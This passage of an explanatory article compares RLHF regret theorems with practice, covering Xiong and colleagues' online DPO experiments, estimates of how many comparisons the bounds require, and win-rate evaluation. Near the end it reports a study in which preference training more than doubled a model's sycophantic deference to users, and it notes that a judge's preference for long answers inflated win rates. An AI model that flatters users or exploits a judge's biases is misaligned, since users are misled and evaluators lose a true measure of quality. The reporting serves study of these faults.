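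| Reward bounds | A known range, often 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 in *Olmo 3*; the raw score of a reward model, with a length penalty, in *Rufus-Air* |
| Objective | Expected reward minus β times the KL divergence | Reward alone, with clipped updates (*Olmo 3*); closeness to specialist models in the final stage of *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Stopping rule | A set number of rounds, then the best or a random policy | Test scores and informal "vibe-tests" (*Olmo 3*); the released version of *Rufus-Air* is iteration 29 of its run |

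Rewards between 0 and 1 fit the theory well, and automatic scores remove the noise of human choice. Dropping the KL penalty is a more serious mismatch with the theory because it sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. Every logarithmic regret bound contains a factor of 1/β or worse, so none of them applies. The older √T rates, which measure regret by reward alone, could still hold if the other conditions were met.

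### From a theorem to an experiment

Xiong and colleagues proved theorems in 2023 and also trained language models, so one can follow a single algorithm from the proof to the run. In its exploring form, each round goes like this:

1. Fit a reward to all comparisons so far, and compute the exact optimal policy for it. This policy is the main agent.
2. Search all policies for the one whose answers are most uncertain relative to the main agent's. This policy is the enhancer.
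3. Draw one answer from each policy for m prompts, and ask people which they prefer.

After the last round, a validation set decides which main agent to keep.

For step 2, the algorithm averages the features of each policy's answers and takes the difference between the two averages. It measures this difference with SpannerSampling's novelty formula, which gives more weight to directions where earlier comparisons are scarce. The enhancer must also stay close enough to the main agent that the KL divergence between them, times β, does not exceed the uncertainty that the comparison would address.

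The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices and a reward that is linear in d known features. With batches of d/(γ²ε²) comparisons and about d·log T rounds, there is very likely some round t₀ in which

J(π⋆) − J(π_t₀) + β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t₀) ≤ c · ε

for a constant c. Here γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, which is never more than 1/4. The total number of comparisons is of order d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithms. The guarantee covers one unidentified round, hence the validation set.

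In the larger of two experiments, the learner was a 7-billion-parameter model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model replaced people, and two passes of DPO over all the data so far replaced the exact optimal policy. Nobody knows how to do the search in step 2 for a neural network. Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for such networks an open problem and write that "we typically resort to heuristic methods". They replaced the enhancer with best-of-8 sampling from the current policy.

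Best-of-8 meets part of the original requirement, because its KL divergence from the current policy is at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, which keeps the enhancer close to that policy. But it selects for high reward rather than uncertainty. Suppose the learner estimates one answer's reward at 0.8 ± 0.01 and another's at 0.5 ± 0.5. Best-of-8 keeps the first, while a search for uncertainty would favor the second, which might be the best of all. The proof depends on choosing uncertain answers like the second, because this limits how often the learner's estimates can be badly wrong in directions it has not yet explored.

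The heuristic worked well anyway. After three rounds, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.17% on AlpacaEval 2, clearly above that of a model trained by offline DPO on the same prompts. With a stronger reward model and more prompts, the win rate rose to 34.79%.

A smaller experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, is closer to one of the proofs. The second answer came from the starting policy, so there was no enhancer to search for. A separate theorem applies to this case if the initial data already cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. The learner began with 25,000 comparisons, collected 52,000 more, and reached an average gold reward of 2.67. Offline DPO reached 2.15 with the same total number of comparisons.

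But the numbers are still far outside the theorem's useful range. The theorem assumes true rewards between 0 and 1, so the starting model is never more than 1 below the optimum. Its bound on this gap contains the term d/(γ√m). With d = 4,096 features and all 52,000 new comparisons counted as one batch of size m, this term is 18 even without γ.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that exact fitting is the right goal. When Xiong and colleagues trained the offline DPO baseline, the version with the lowest validation loss usually did not have the highest gold reward. The version with the highest reward could appear after two or three passes over the data, when the model had already begun to overfit.

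The theorems still cover a learner that has known, fixed features and carries out each step exactly. They support the general plan of collecting new comparisons between two policies that differ in informative ways, but they don't provide a numerical guarantee for either of the language models that Xiong and colleagues trained.

### Counting the comparisons

With d = 4,096 and a target gap of ε = 0.1, the formula d²/ε² gives about 1.7 billion comparisons, but it leaves out several factors. For rewards that use the whole range from 0 to 1, 1/γ² is at least 26. The number of rounds is the larger solution of T = d·log T, about 44,000, which adds another factor of about 11. Including both factors brings the total to about 460 billion comparisons, before multiplying by the constants in the proof.

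This table compares the simple formula with published counts. The third column gives the gap that d/√n allows for 4,096 features. The last column gives the number of features for which the same comparisons would be enough for a gap of 0.1.

| Comparisons | Number n | Gap allowed for 4,096 features | Features covered at a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 30,000 | 24 | 17 |
| Xiong and colleagues, smaller experiment | 77,000 | 15 | 28 |
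| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 164,000 | 10 | 40 |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | 200,000 | 9.2 | 45 |
| Olmo 3, version without extended reasoning | 260,000 | 8.0 | 51 |
| Llama 2, new and public data | 2.9 million | 2.4 | 170 |
| Needed according to the formula | 1.7 billion | 0.1 | 4,096 |

The third row is the training set for a reward model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). The 260,000 figure comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which has 125,000 pairs based on the size rule, 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 from longer conversations. Only some of the table's counts are for choices made by people.

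None of these data sets brings the allowed gap below 1, so the formula still permits a result worse than no training. Later theorems don't change this much. For rewards up to 1, the label bound for SpannerSampling is the same 1.7 billion when β and ε are both 0.1. Its better rate lowers the bound only for smaller gaps, such as ε = 0.01, where it is about 17 billion labels instead of 170 billion.

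The formula gives a number of comparisons that is enough in the worst case, so some problems may need fewer. If people's preferences depended on only 170 of the 4,096 directions, and the learner knew which ones, Llama 2's data would be about enough, ignoring constant factors. Real preferences may well be that simple. To turn this into a guarantee, someone would have to measure the effective number of directions and prove a bound that uses it.

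### Why authors leave out the proofs

Papers usually don't explain why they omit formal analysis, so one has to infer most of the reasons from design choices and from remarks by theorists.

One reason is that the reward function may change during training, which leaves no fixed best policy from which to measure regret. This happens in *DeepSeek-V4*, where reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. Developers have also moved away from the Bradley–Terry model for practical reasons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models generalized better than traditional Bradley–Terry ones. A theorem that assumes Bradley–Terry choices would therefore not describe the method the developers chose.

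A second problem, which theorists openly acknowledge, is that many algorithms with good regret bounds require too much computation. Wu and Sun write that, as a result, "we cannot easily leverage the algorithmic ideas in prior work" to improve RLHF in practice. They also criticize practitioners for often ignoring whether the reward model is accurate and whether PPO explores enough.

Their own algorithm avoids that problem, but its bound on the number of comparisons is also little help to a developer with a budget for 30,000. If the learner requests a comparison only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold u, the bound is of order d⁴/u², where d is the number of features, and the threshold adds at most u·√d to the regret in each round. To keep that addition to 0.1 with 4,096 features, u must be about 0.0016, which makes the bound about 10²⁰ comparisons.

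Proofs also tend to lag behind the methods developers use. *Olmo 3* lists seven changes to GRPO, including dropping groups of answers that all received the same reward, removing the KL penalty, allowing larger increases than decreases in probability, and no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each change alters the objective or the distribution of the training data. The known results about where GRPO converges depend on the standard deviation and the penalty, so they don't apply to the modified version. A new proof might take months, and the recipe may change again by then.

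Experiments answer questions about training choices, such as whether to use a KL penalty, faster than formal analysis does. *Olmo 3* reports that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty and found better results without it after a certain amount of training. With the penalty, scores on some criteria fell as training continued. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compared the average scores of several versions trained with DPO at different learning rates. Such tests apply to the actual model, data and code, which no available theorem does, but their results may not hold for another model or reward.

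Developers don't always wait to understand why a method works before using it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two tricks that stopped sudden jumps in the loss and says that a theoretical understanding of why they work "remains an open question for now". The developers needed a stable run and could see whether they had one without that understanding. The tricks concern the earlier training on general text, not preference learning, but developers probably take a similar attitude in both stages.

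Researchers can publish without providing both formal analysis and large experiments. Machine-learning conferences accept papers without proofs, and companies can release technical reports without conference review. Theory papers can also omit large experiments, as the conference version of the XPO paper does.

### What theory has contributed anyway

Practical RLHF work does use mathematics. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy, and *Olmo 3* still uses the method. The derivation is exact and needs no bound on the number of comparisons. It is useful whether or not the labels come from people, although interpreting the result as an optimal policy does depend on the preference model.

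A short calculation by Xiong and colleagues led to another improvement. An existing method, RSO, uses rejection sampling from the starting policy to imitate the optimal policy for a fitted reward. If a typical answer's reward is 1 below the best possible and β = 0.1, RSO accepts only e^(−10) of the answers, or about one in 22,000. With a limited budget, the sample imitates the target poorly. The improvement is to approach the target in steps, lowering β gradually and sampling each time from the previous step's policy. With 11 steps, the acceptance rate per step is e^(−10/11), or about 40%.

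In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, this multi-step version raised the average gold reward from 2.25 to 2.59. The calculation was right about the bottleneck, but it does not guarantee such a gain, because it assumes exact sampling and the experiment instead trained a network at each step.

*Olmo 3* does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, a choice that also follows from looking at a formula. Dividing would weight the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer five times as heavily on problems the policy solves 1% or 99% of the time as on problems it solves half the time.

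Even the imitation stage of *DeepSeek-V4* is connected to the theory. It minimizes the KL divergence of the new model from each specialist, weighted by importance. With a single specialist π_E, the identity J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_r) shows that this is the same as maximizing the regularized objective for the reward β·log(π_E/π₀). With several specialists, the best policy is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. For instance, if two equally important specialists assign two answers probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the result is (0.75, 0.25). The theory therefore gives the policy that exact training would converge to, but it doesn't measure how good the specialists are.

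The evidence that theory predicted successful practices is weaker. Wu and Sun recommend comparing the latest policy with an older one, because two answers from the same increasingly predictable policy may be too similar for a comparison to provide much information. But Anthropic's team had already compared models from different stages of training in 2022, according to Xiong and colleagues, and Llama 2's developers varied the randomness of sampling. In these cases, theory explained a practice that engineers had found without it. The advantage of fresh comparisons over a fixed data set is a better example of a prediction, because Xiong and colleagues derived it and then tested it with an equal number of labels, although weekly data collection was already common.

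Useful guarantees may be easier to prove when rewards come from automatic checks, which avoid the uncertainty about human choice. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) refers to such guarantees in its title. A *non-vacuous* bound rules out at least some possible outcomes, which the label counts above fail to do for preference learning.

### What experiments report instead

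The most common substitute for a guarantee is a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the new model's answer to a competitor's. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 prompts, the online model of Xiong and colleagues won 42 comparisons against offline DPO, lost 13 and tied 45. Counting a tie as half a win gives 64.5%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. RSO scored 53% against DPO, with a standard error of about 4 points, so that result doesn't show which method is better.

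These errors cover only the choice of prompts and the judge's randomness, not a bias that affects every comparison. In the larger experiment, the model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.49%, about six points above its length-adjusted rate. A large part of its apparent success came from the judge's preference for long answers. Xiong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between the adjusted score and human annotators. That supports using the score to compare existing models, but the correlation might fall if developers trained a new model specifically to score well with a similar judge.

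A curve of reward against KL divergence is closer to what the theorems measure. Xiong and colleagues saved the model every 400 training steps and plotted its gold reward against its KL divergence from the starting policy. Each round's curve lay above the previous one. Since the regularized objective J is the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a curve that is higher at every KL divergence means a better J for every β. But the curve doesn't show the suboptimality gap, because nobody knows the best possible J, and the rewards it plots are only as accurate as the gold reward model.

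A good average can also hide a specific fault. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrongly deferred to users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the training on automatic checks. Pairs based on the size rule caused a larger increase than pairs judged by a GPT model. A regret bound limits the loss in one overall reward, so it would not have revealed this problem either; someone had to suspect it and design a test.

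Researchers can also test a judge on human choices it never saw. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a large model as the gold judge of short stories, and the model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. That is respectable, since two people agree only about 70% of the time in typical preference data, according to Xiong and colleagues. Smaller reward models then learned to match the gold judge, and the best training method raised one model's agreement with it from 60.0% to 83.2%.

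But the 79% applies to stories that already existed. The paper notes that it does not show that such a judge would agree with people on stories a policy writes after training against it. Reward models are most likely to fail on such outputs, and checking them requires new human comparisons, which many of these recipes were designed to avoid.
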